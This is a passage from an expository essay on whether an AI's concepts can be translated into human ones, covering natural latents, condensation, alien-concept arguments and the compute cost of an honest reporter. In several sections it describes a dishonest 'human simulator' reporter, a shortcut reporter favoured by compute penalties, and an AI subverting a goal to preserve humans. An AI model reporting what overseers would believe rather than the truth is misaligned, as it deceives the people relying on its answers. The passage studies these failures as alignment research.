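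Real cases meet the theorems' conditions only approximately, so the theorems allow for errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty (entropy) before it lands and none once someone has seen the result. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits, and redundancy holds to within ε₂ bits for each part, then someone who knows the mediator has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant quantity.

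They illustrate this bound with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches and ε₁ = 0.

The redundant quantity is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second usually has the same median. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, calculated over all possible numbers of heads in the two batches.

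A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The median is therefore in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 0.06. The uncertainty in that range is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

With ε₂ = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. Only the second batch contributes error, and using this fact in the proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

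The guarantee works in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but the same median is compatible with many biases, since a majority of heads could come from a coin that lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The median is nearly redundant but isn't a mediator, so it isn't a natural latent.

### What the guarantee assumes

Each assumption could fail when Alice is a person and Bob is a capable AI. One assumption is that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but an AI worth consulting will probably predict many things better than people can. Wentworth and Lorell limit this problem by requiring agreement only on these two chosen parts.

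In the SmartVault, whether the diamond's presence is redundant depends heavily on which parts one chooses. If X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of camera footage, the diamond's presence is not exactly redundant, because a perfect hack makes the footage look the same with or without the diamond. It may still be approximately redundant. If the footage shows the diamond and there is a one in a million chance (an invented figure) that the footage is faked, the remaining uncertainty about the diamond's presence is about 0.00002 bits.

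But this figure is an average over all cases. Bob's latent could ignore hacks and still satisfy a bound of that size, even though hacks are the cases in which the owners most need an honest answer. To cover hacks, the observables would have to be parts of the vault itself, such as the two halves of the diamond, and the person and the AI would have to agree in their predictions about those parts.

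Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner showed why this matters in a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint. If we describe them by their two positions, the side they are on is redundant, because we can work it out from either position. We could also describe them by their centre of mass and the displacement from one to the other, as physicists often do. We can't work out the side from the displacement, so it is no longer redundant.

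Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one kind of division. Things directly affect only what is near them, so it makes sense to treat each small patch of space and time as a variable rather than mix the states of distant patches. One reviewer remained sceptical, since a centre of mass combines the states of many particles and is still a reasonable variable. *Natural Latents* does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that the agents can agree on some division.

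The strength of the guarantee also depends on how we group the data. If we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables, the proven error bound is poor, because it grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell get a much better bound by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if both observables reveal some common fact and are independent given that fact. Suppose that X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ matches it 90% of the time. Seeing one tells you nothing certain about the other, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant, which is far from a natural latent because it leaves all 0.53 bits of their shared information unexplained. X₁ would explain the correlation, but it is also far from a natural latent, because someone who sees only X₂ has 0.47 bits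 of uncertainty about X₁.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are usually approximate. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the "hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which latents. The theorems do not address whether most human words refer to natural latents, which is the human-compatibility claim again.

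### The 2023 critique and the 2025 theorems

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the earlier programme's theorems often described the limit of infinite distance, whereas people use abstractions at ordinary distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a metre away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that finite cases were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely meet this objection, since they apply to finite systems and their errors can be calculated, as with Carol's coin. They also come with full proofs, whereas the reviewers had found only informal arguments for the earlier claims about minimal latents.

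The reviewers also thought that Wentworth had overstated what he had shown. He had called it "basically proven" that our universe has low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but his theorems did not cover how large a summary has to be. He conceded that he had been overexcited. The later theorems do not settle the size either, because even the smallest mediator could be very large. They also do not cover how a system encodes an abstraction, and therefore whether anyone can do the translation with little compute.

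In their critique, the reviewers complained that they had seen no major test of the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and that he was using experiments to find the right theory, not to build a defensible case for it. The complaint still applies to the 2025 paper, which is entirely theoretical.

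Alice and Bob could have exactly the same information in their summaries and still divide it into different concepts. People describe a spinning gear by its rotation speed, ω, and its temperature, *T*, but another mind might track mixtures such as ω² × *T* and ω × *T*². Wentworth expects most minds to use a fairly distinct set of abstractions instead of a continuous range of mixtures like these. But his theorem with Lorell identifies natural latents only up to relabelling. Since speed and temperature can be recovered from those two mixtures, the two pairs are equivalent under the theorem.

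### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is about how to divide information into concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk, where a clerk answers visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. If a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook that has any of the matching tags. The set of notebooks is judged only by the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

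If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a clerk who gets questions about both subjects will carry that explanation twice. Moving it to a third notebook with the tags of both avoids the repetition. Keeping the text short therefore separates what several answers have in common from what is specific to one. In the mathematical version, the answers are the given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the tags record which answers each latent contributes to.

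Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, provides an example small enough to count. A fair coin chooses a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The sequence contains four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The bits that a clerk has to fetch depend on how the notebooks store the topic:

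| Where the topic is | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each word's notebook | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| In word 1's notebook, and in one that words 2 and 3 share | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| In one notebook that all three words share | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row is a perfect condensation because, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we fix it.

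Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables must correspond. The match is between bundles of concepts. Each bundle contains a concept and all the broader concepts above it, which are those that contribute to the same answers and to others as well. Each bundle determines its counterpart in the other condensation. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate, and some information may turn up in neighbouring concepts. Two minds that organise their knowledge well enough for the same questions can therefore translate between their conceptual schemes, even if their concepts don't match one by one.

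*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) outlines how close the match should be in other cases. If both condensations keep the scopes of their concepts well apart, the concepts should match one to one. If only one does, a single one of its concepts may match several of the other's concepts taken together. If neither does, a small set of concepts in one should still be enough to determine any concept in the other. Eisenstat says he can prove results like these but wants to better understand how widely they apply.

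He illustrates the loosest kind of match with a random walk, in which a marker repeatedly moves one step up or down at random. One model might record the marker's position halfway through the walk, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at slightly different times. A few positions from one model are enough to estimate any position in the other well, even though the recorded positions do not match one to one.

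According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that there is one correct way to represent the world. The theorem nevertheless describes conditions under which there is a correct set of concepts, apart from relabelling.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Both agents must start from the same given variables, which Demski suggests thinking of as the questions that interest them. A person and an AI with different interests could therefore both condense well and still form different concepts. Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. Eisenstat suspects that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points in a visual scene, will not satisfy even the looser conditions he has proposed so far.

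The theory counts the information a clerk has to fetch but not the computation needed to use it. Even so, it has some bearing on how much computation it would take to run a translator. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, points out that someone with well-condensed information can answer typical questions from a small part of it. Christiano and colleagues feared that a translator would have to search through a large share of a predictor's variables for each question, but it would not have to if predictors organised their knowledge this way.

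The theory does not show that training produces such predictors, and it includes no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner devised a method for scoring the features that standard techniques extract from small language models, but did not test whether two high-scoring sets of features contain the same concepts. Kirchner suggests a fairly simple test, extracting features twice from different random starting points and comparing the results.

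## The view that concepts grow more alien with capability

The guarantee that natural latents provide may not extend to a system that predicts far better than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects such a system's concepts to have little in common with ours.

### Yudkowsky in 2022 and 2024

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 33, he argues that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Nobody could read its matrices of numbers, and he thought anyone who could would very likely find little that translates into human thinking. On this view, better tools for looking inside a model would solve only half of the problem, because what they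 revealed would still need translating. He gives no evidence about GPT-3's internals in point 33, and he called the list a poorly organised set of rants.

He took a more graded view in a June 2024 comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expected an AI's ontology to match ours noticeably in the parts that only predict the natural world, and he wouldn't have been surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expected a worse match for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the worst match for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals.

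"Easy to understand" is his example of a reflective concept. Whether a proof is easy depends on who is reading it, and an AI that has nothing like effort might not have the concept. It might instead sort problems by how they respond to seven different categories of method, or only by whether it can predict them. He hedged even on this example, because the concept is general enough that he wouldn't be astonished if an AI shared it.

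Martin Randall, another commenter, found the contrast with 2022 stark but couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or was being more careful in conversation. The two statements also don't settle whether the mismatch grows with capability. The 2024 comment ranks concepts by subject, not by how capable the AI is. The ranking could still imply growth, because a system that only forecasts video needs few concepts about its own actions and limits, while one that carries out long projects needs many.

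### Which questions would stay cheap

If Yudkowsky's ranking is right, the cost of an honest answer depends heavily on the question. Three questions about the SmartVault illustrate this:

| Question | What the concept depends on | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Objects in the world | Best |
| Could the guards still stop the thief? | What an agent can do | Worse |
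| Would the owners find this plan easy to understand? | The thinker's own limits | Worst |

Christiano and colleagues built their problem around questions like the first, so the standard example may be one of the easier cases. The owners will also want to know whether a plan is good for them and whether they could still correct the system afterwards. Yudkowsky counts human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as heavily reflective. If he is right, the questions that matter most would be among the hardest to translate.

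It is not obvious which concepts are reflective. One commenter gave "appealing" as an example of a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of ordinary ones. Randall objected to calling "marriage" ordinary, because after an annulment a Catholic priest may say two people were never married while their neighbours say they were. The first commenter also suggested that one can restate any reflective concept as a set of facts about the speaker.

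That suggestion weakens the case that translation takes a lot of work. People are part of the AI's environment, and what they find easy to understand is a fact about them. Lucius Bushnaq argued in the same discussion that a system which predicts human behaviour efficiently will probably have fairly explicit variables for human values. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the correct answer. Wentworth later accepted that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do, but thought the human version might still be a natural concept for predicting people.

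To answer the third question, an honest reporter has to use a model of people, just as a human simulator does. The simulator feeds the predicted video into that model, while the honest reporter has to feed in what the plan really involves. Supplying that information could still be difficult if the plan relies on something that people have no words for.

### What Wentworth thinks would follow

In his post, Wentworth looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would turn them into Yudkowsky's. He compares two people's beliefs to two copies of a program that differ in a single parameter, which can be enough to make their outputs very different. His candidate for the parameter is whether natural abstraction works. He gives only about a 10–20% chance that it fails, but when he supposes that it does, he reaches roughly Yudkowsky's conclusions, and a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable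 to him.

His story assumes that somebody builds goal-directed AIs far more powerful than people. If human concepts have no faithful translation into such an AI's ontology, the AI cannot reliably represent what an instruction means. An AI with the goal of preserving humans would preserve whatever fit its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fit the concept and took fewer resources. Tools for reading its internals would find rough correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility would remain a hope only if the concept were natural enough to translate into the AI's ontology.

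Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. He expects instead that in such a world a faithful translation would exist but be long, so developers would need very high precision to instil it. He adds that AIs' ontologies would, if anything, become more alien as the AIs became more powerful. The worry about translation depends on this claim, but he presents it as a step in the post's story and gives no separate argument for it.

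Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about training. Even if a mapping of modest size exists, he doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect that kind of training to work either, and that his hopes don't generally depend on it. The equivalent search problem for a reporter would be that training fails to find a translator even though one with a short description exists.

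### The quantum-field model and the exam

A commenter asked how a system could be good at dealing with people and still not share their concepts. Wentworth answered with the example of a hypothetical AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. The model contains human concepts in some sense, because it simulates humans, but the AI never reasons with those concepts. To give it an instruction about a company, someone would have to specify the company in terms of quantum fields.

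The commenter replied that such an AI could surely switch to human concepts when needed, as in a physics exam. Wentworth asked why it would do so. He argued that it could simulate what happens after each sound it might make and choose the one that best achieves its goal. In an exam, it would do best by predicting the grader as a physical system, without considering what the questions mean. It would become a human simulator with a perfect score because its own concepts are so far from ours. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and said his median view is different.

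Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the example: if the AI learned to predict text by simulating the people who wrote it, training must have made it very good at reading people's words and opinions out of the fields. But a human simulator also needs to recover what people say, and this ability doesn't show that the AI can describe in human terms something that nobody in the simulation has noticed.

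David Jilk disputed the premise, arguing that an AI with an ontology wholly incommensurable with ours could not understand our textbooks and would have to rebuild science by experiment, which might take decades or longer. This is a fairly strong argument against the possibility that a system with totally alien concepts could quickly become powerful. It is weaker against a system whose concepts can be connected to ours, but only through a very long translation.

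### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, supplied the best-known picture of concepts becoming alien. He drew it for a talk in about 2017, as a curve of how easily people can understand models of increasing strength. Evan Hubinger published it two years later in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah, who was then at OpenAI. The curve has four stages:

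1. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes.
3. Models become easier to read again as they approach human performance, because their concepts become crisp and recognisable.
4. Beyond human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and models become harder to read.

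Hubinger illustrates the third stage with two image classifiers, AlexNet and InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is stronger and easier to interpret. Olah later compared more models in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. Among models that recognise handwritten digits, he wrote, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional models are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier than those, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic.

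None of them concerns the fourth stage. When a reader of Hubinger's post asked where to place AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. By the final decline, he meant that abstractions take more and more work to understand, though they are extremely useful to anyone who masters them. Hubinger thought the decline might occur only when the reader is an unaided human. With AI assistance, legibility might keep rising or level off.

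Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, did not think the image classifiers were strong evidence. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. For example, people easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to identify them from the wiring of a brain.

The early part of the curve may not hold outside vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that it applies to language models, because one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah warned people not to take the graph too seriously, and a later test on image models found that scale alone did not make them easier to interpret. Olah also suggested several other explanations for the trend he had seen, including superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated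 features. If superposition causes the dip, how easy a network is to interpret reveals little about whether its concepts are human.

The curve also doesn't measure how hard it is to translate a model's concepts into human ones. A model could acquire thousands of concepts that nobody understands and still have a clear variable for the diamond. The worry is justified only if the new concepts replace the familiar ones or make them harder to find.

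*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) expects the final decline for some concepts but not others. Once a system can reliably recognize dogs, there may be no better way to do it than with the features people use, so its concept of a dog need not become more alien as it improves. Theoretical concepts are more open to change, as fundamental physics has changed enormously since the ancient Greeks while our idea of a dog has not. According to the essay, a system beyond human level would very likely invent new mathematics and physics. It would probably also invent many concepts for particular purposes, just as "pawn" is useful only to someone thinking about chess.

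This ordering seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's, which puts electrons among the likeliest matches. Both could be right if an advanced system keeps a concept close to our electron and adds a deeper theory beneath it. The translator would then need another layer between the system's basic variables and ours, as in the example of molecules, atoms and fields. The essay adds that new concepts might suddenly break a working translator. Developers would then have to redo the translation work each time the predictor learned something fundamental.

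### Whether concepts depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more philosophical argument for alien concepts. It argues that two systems share abstractions mainly because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a person who has never met a computer won't have the concept "laptop". Defenders of natural abstraction can accept both cases by claiming only that systems with similar senses and surroundings will share abstractions. The essay then uses a small game to argue that the systems must also have similar constraints and goals.

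The game has a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and a cursor that can move between pixels and flip their color. A player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and play perfectly. A program that has to be short will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second short program, whose goal is to make the outer rim white and the inner 4 by 4 square black, will probably use "rim" and "middle" instead.

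These two sets of concepts are unrelated. Each half has 10 rim pixels and 8 middle pixels, so knowing that a pixel is on the rim gives no clue to which half it is in. But both programs also track the cursor's row and column, and "top half" just means the first three rows, so a translator for the second program would need only one short rule. The example shows that goals can change which concepts a system forms, but it does not show that translating between them takes much work.

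*Abstractions are not Natural* concludes that a hypothesis with all these conditions comes close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts. It challenges defenders to name an abstraction that stays the same when senses, constraints and goals change. In his reply, Wentworth accepted only the condition that the systems share mostly the same environment. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He thinks weaker systems use different subsets of one discrete set of natural abstractions, while very capable general systems can use nearly all of them and pick up new ones when needed.

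Wentworth argues that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly. It could avoid them by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this might take exponentially more computation or data. It could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. On this argument, the quantum-field AI is possible in principle but would need far too many resources to arise in practice. Greater capability could change this. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an advanced system is better able to use concepts that require a lot of resources, and that some alien concepts might reduce the resources needed to solve hard problems.

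Shared surroundings also include other agents. If both programs played on one board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. An AI that works among people is in a similar position, and one that learns from human text has another reason to learn the concepts expressed in human language. Photographs and scientific measurements also reflect human choices about what to record. If the agreement comes mainly from this shared data, it may weaken as systems learn more from self-play, simulations and their own experiments, but it should last if it comes mainly from the structure of the world.

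### What would count against each view

Wentworth has said that a lack of convergence among systems under different pressures, constraints or goals would refute natural abstraction, provided that the systems share an environment and have fairly general capabilities. Defenders could explain any failure to converge by saying that one of the systems wasn't general enough, so a fair test would have to fix the standard of generality beforehand. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set is easier to test now, because it implies that even weaker systems won't use a continuous range of different abstractions.

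An abstraction that persists when senses, constraints and goals all change would damage the argument in *Abstractions are not Natural*. One commenter proposed the counting numbers as an example. The essay's challenge is too easy to win as it stands, because somebody can always build a limited system that lacks a given concept, whereas Wentworth's claim is about capable systems.

The final decline in interpretability that Olah proposes would be in doubt if models far beyond human performance were as easy to interpret as models near it. To confirm that translation had become harder, researchers would have to show that familiar concepts were harder to locate, not just find a few alien ones.

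Yudkowsky doesn't say what observation would refute his view, and he already allows that an AI's thoughts about electrons might match ours. But his ranking implies that reflective concepts should be the hardest to match, so a short, reliable mapping for many of them in a very capable AI would count against it. For the concept of difficulty, an internal variable that governs how a model spends its effort and corresponds closely to what people mean by the word would be stronger evidence than fluent use of the word "easy". A fluent language model may only have learned when people use the word.

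## Whether a translation that exists is also affordable

Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which a person's concept must be a function of an AI's variables. But a function can exist even if nobody can compute it in a reasonable time, so their result leaves open how much computation it would take to find a translator or to run one.

### A concept stored in scrambled form

Suppose a person describes the contents of the SmartVault by a list of 100 yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Call the list X. The predictor stores only Y = *f*(X), where *f* is a one-way function, meaning that it is quick to compute but extremely slow to reverse. Suppose also that *f* gives a different output for every list and hides the diamond's entry as well as it hides the rest. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

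Only one list could have produced Y, so Y determines X and the conditional entropy H(X | Y) is 0 bits. The translator is also short to describe. It goes through the possible lists, applies *f* to each until the result equals Y, and then reads off the entry for the diamond. But there are 2^100 lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all.

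A program that translates perfectly might fit on a page and still take too long for anyone to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why description length doesn't capture this problem. If we ignore running time, the shortest program for a function and the shortest program for its inverse have nearly the same length, because we can always reverse the function by trying every input. With a time limit, a short program for one no longer guarantees a short program for the other.

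Formally, a program can compute a one-way function in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, *n*. Any polynomial-time program that tries to reverse the function succeeds with a probability that eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c*, however large *c* is. Modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

There is no obvious reason for a trained predictor to encrypt its knowledge, but milder versions of the problem are easier to imagine. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller gaps in computation also matter in machine learning, such as the gap between a network with a fixed number of layers and a system that can take as many steps as it needs. A small reporter with only a few layers might be unable to undo processing that took the predictor many layers.

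### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) limits the reader to a given set of prediction rules, V. For a reporter, V could be every rule that runs within its compute limit.

Let D be the diamond's entry in the list. H_V(D | Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it predicts D from Y, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the true answer. H_V(D) is the same quantity for rules that don't see Y. The usable information is the difference:

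I_V(Y → D) = H_V(D) − H_V(D | Y)

If the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, H_V(D) is 1 bit. A reader with unlimited computation can work out D exactly from Y, so Y gives it 1 bit of usable information. A reporter with a day to answer can only guess, so it gets essentially 0 bits. If a weaker scrambling let the reporter be 90% confident and right nine times out of ten, its remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, leaving 0.53 bits of usable information.

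Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information depends on direction. It is high from X to *f*(X) and very low from *f*(X) back to X. Computation can also create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted text and the plain text are equally informative about any question, because enough computation can recover either from the other. But a person or a language model learns almost nothing from the encrypted text until somebody decrypts it. How much a reporter can learn about a fact from a predictor therefore depends on how far the predictor's own computation has already put that fact into readable form.

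Information that one reader can barely use may take another reader little computation to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that a limited reader can use. Suppose the predictor holds two random bits, and the diamond is present when they differ. A reporter that can only take a weighted sum of the two bits does no better than chance, while a tiny network with one hidden layer always answers correctly.

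Scrambling also affects whether a reporter can learn at all. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true randomness. If a generator turns 100 random bits into 10,000, the output still has only 100 bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to a polynomial-time observer, such output has entropy nearly equal to its length and almost no learnable structure. If a predictor scrambled its knowledge this well, a reporter in training could not distinguish that knowledge from noise.

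### Why the translator might cost no more than the predictor

Abram Demski raised with Christiano the problem of how much computation the correct translation takes to run. If that amount has no limit, no training method can be sure of producing the translation, so Demski thought a solution would need an argument that a limit exists.

Christiano replied that the cost may have no absolute limit but could still have one relative to the predictor. Suppose a predictor "knows" a fact only if it acts on that fact to lower its loss, the error score that training minimises. Christiano then saw some hope that

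cost of the translator ≤ cost of the relevant part of the predictor + a term for the human model

The idea is that a predictor can't use a fact until it has the fact in a form that can change its forecast. The predictor has already done the computation needed to put the fact in that form, so a translator can read off the result or, at worst, repeat the same steps. The translator must then express the result in human concepts, which takes a fixed amount of computation that depends on the human model. Christiano did not offer a proof.

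Whether this limit holds for the scrambled vault depends on where Y came from and how the predictor uses it. If the predictor computed Y by applying *f* in the ordinary way, it must have had X first. A reporter that can read every step of the computation, and not only what the predictor stores at the end, can take X from the earlier step. If the predictor instead holds a secret key and unscrambles Y whenever it makes a forecast, the translator can use the same key and routine. Translation then takes no more computation than the unscrambling the predictor already does, although somebody still has to find the key among the predictor's parameters.

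Y might also have come from outside the predictor. For example, a thief's encrypted message might appear in the footage, and the predictor might copy it into the forecast video without decrypting it. The message's meaning doesn't affect that forecast, so by Christiano's definition the predictor doesn't know the meaning, and an honest reporter can answer that it doesn't know either.

A login system is a harder case for the proposed limit. Many computers store a one-way scramble of each user's password instead of the password itself. When somebody types a password, the computer scrambles it and compares the result with the stored one, without ever recovering the original password. A predictor could likewise keep only a scrambled record of yesterday's vault and use it to forecast whether an alarm for changed contents will go off. Checking whether the contents have changed would be quick, but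 if they have, working out where the diamond was yesterday would be hopelessly slow.

### How the limit depends on what "knows" means

The login system's stored value seems to pass the rough test for knowledge that Christiano and colleagues use, because it tracks the password and this makes the system work better. It also seems to show another sign they list, that the output would have scored worse if the password had been different. Yet recovering the password from the stored value could take longer than anyone can wait. If these signs were enough for knowledge, the proposed limit on the translator's computation would be false.

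But Christiano and colleagues allow that an example could show all the signs of knowledge without seeming to involve any. The natural response is that the login system knows only whether an entry matches. This response preserves the limit by reducing what an honest reporter has to answer.

Demski tried to make the definition of knowledge precise. A person with an encrypted manual doesn't, in any practical sense, know what it says, so knowledge should require that some reasonably short and fast program can produce the answer. In Demski's provisional version, a program of K bits that takes T steps must satisfy K + log₂ T < L, for some chosen limit L.

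Because the test counts only the logarithm of running time, even an enormous running time adds little to the score. Suppose, again with invented lengths, that the program that unscrambles the vault by brute force is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^100 steps. Its score is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. A dictionary-like translator of 10,000 bits that answers in 2^30 steps, or about a billion, scores 10,030. Any limit that admits the usable translator also admits the brute-force program, which would run for billions of years. A definition meant to guarantee answers in a practical amount of time would have to count time much more heavily.

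A stricter definition can also exclude facts that the owners care about. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing an untouched vault in front of the camera, then takes the diamond. Once the screen is in place, nothing behind it affects the video. A predictor scored only on the video can do well without working out whether the thief took the diamond, and working it out wouldn't lower its loss. So even if it does work this out, on Christiano's definition it doesn't know that the diamond is gone.

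That may matter less than it seems. The owners mainly need to know whether the video shows a diamond because there is one in front of a working camera. Christiano and colleagues say they need this distinction and can do without a detailed account of what happened instead. The predictor has to account for the screen to forecast the video, so the translator should be able to report, with the resources it has, that the camera no longer shows the room, and the owners could reject the plan for that reason alone.

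The definition also doesn't require the translator to report everything that follows from the predictor's state. That would be unreasonable to expect, because it could take far more computation than the predictor uses. For example, a predictor may represent the positions of a row of dominoes in a forecast that ends before anyone pushes the first one. Whether the last domino would fall follows from those positions, but the predictor never had to compute it.

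### A small overhead can still lose the comparison

Even if Christiano's limit holds, it doesn't mean the translator needs less compute than the human simulator. In his example, the translator uses 0.1% as much compute as the predictor, so the amount it needs still grows without bound as the predictor grows.

Let the predictor use N operations per question, so that the translator uses 0.001N, and let the simulator use a fixed number, H. The two cost the same when

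0.001N = H, or N = 1,000H

Beyond that size, the simulator is cheaper. If H is a trillion operations (again an invented figure), the crossover comes at N = 10^15:

| Predictor, N | Translator | Simulator | Translator as a share of N | Simulator as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
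| 10^18 | 10^15 | 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The term for the human model moves the crossover to a slightly smaller N. If it adds 2 × 10^11 operations to the translator, the two operation counts are equal at N = 1,000 × (10^12 − 2 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^14.

Christiano and colleagues require that a system with an honest reporter run in about the same time as one without. In the last row, the translator makes the whole system only 0.1% slower, so it easily meets this requirement. But it also uses a thousand times as much computation as the simulator, so a training process that preferred the reporter using less computation would choose the simulator. A developer who could recognise the translator would gladly accept the extra computation, but the developer is relying on the amount of computation to tell the two apart.

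The comparison changes if the simulator's computation grows with the predictor, or if developers count computation differently. One proposal in the same report counts all the predictor's computation that a reporter relies on, as well as the reporter's own. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor finishes last. The translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. If that point comes 60% of the way through (an invented figure), the translator's total is 0.6N + 0.001N and the simulator's is N + H, so the translator uses less computation at every predictor size.

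Christiano and colleagues found a dishonest reporter that undercuts the penalty on computation. In their example, a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than the translator if it answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut also saves computation on the training questions, the penalty favors the dishonest reporter.

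### Matching two ontologies by structure

So far we have assumed that somebody already has a translator. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to find one without any labelled answers. He considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its old model of the world, and which then adopts a better model that doesn't contain them. The agent needs a map from the new states to the old ones, just as *c* maps the AI's states to human ones.

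De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. He looks for a map from the new model to the old one and another map back. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predicted observations should also match. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches, measured by how far the predicted probabilities diverge, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

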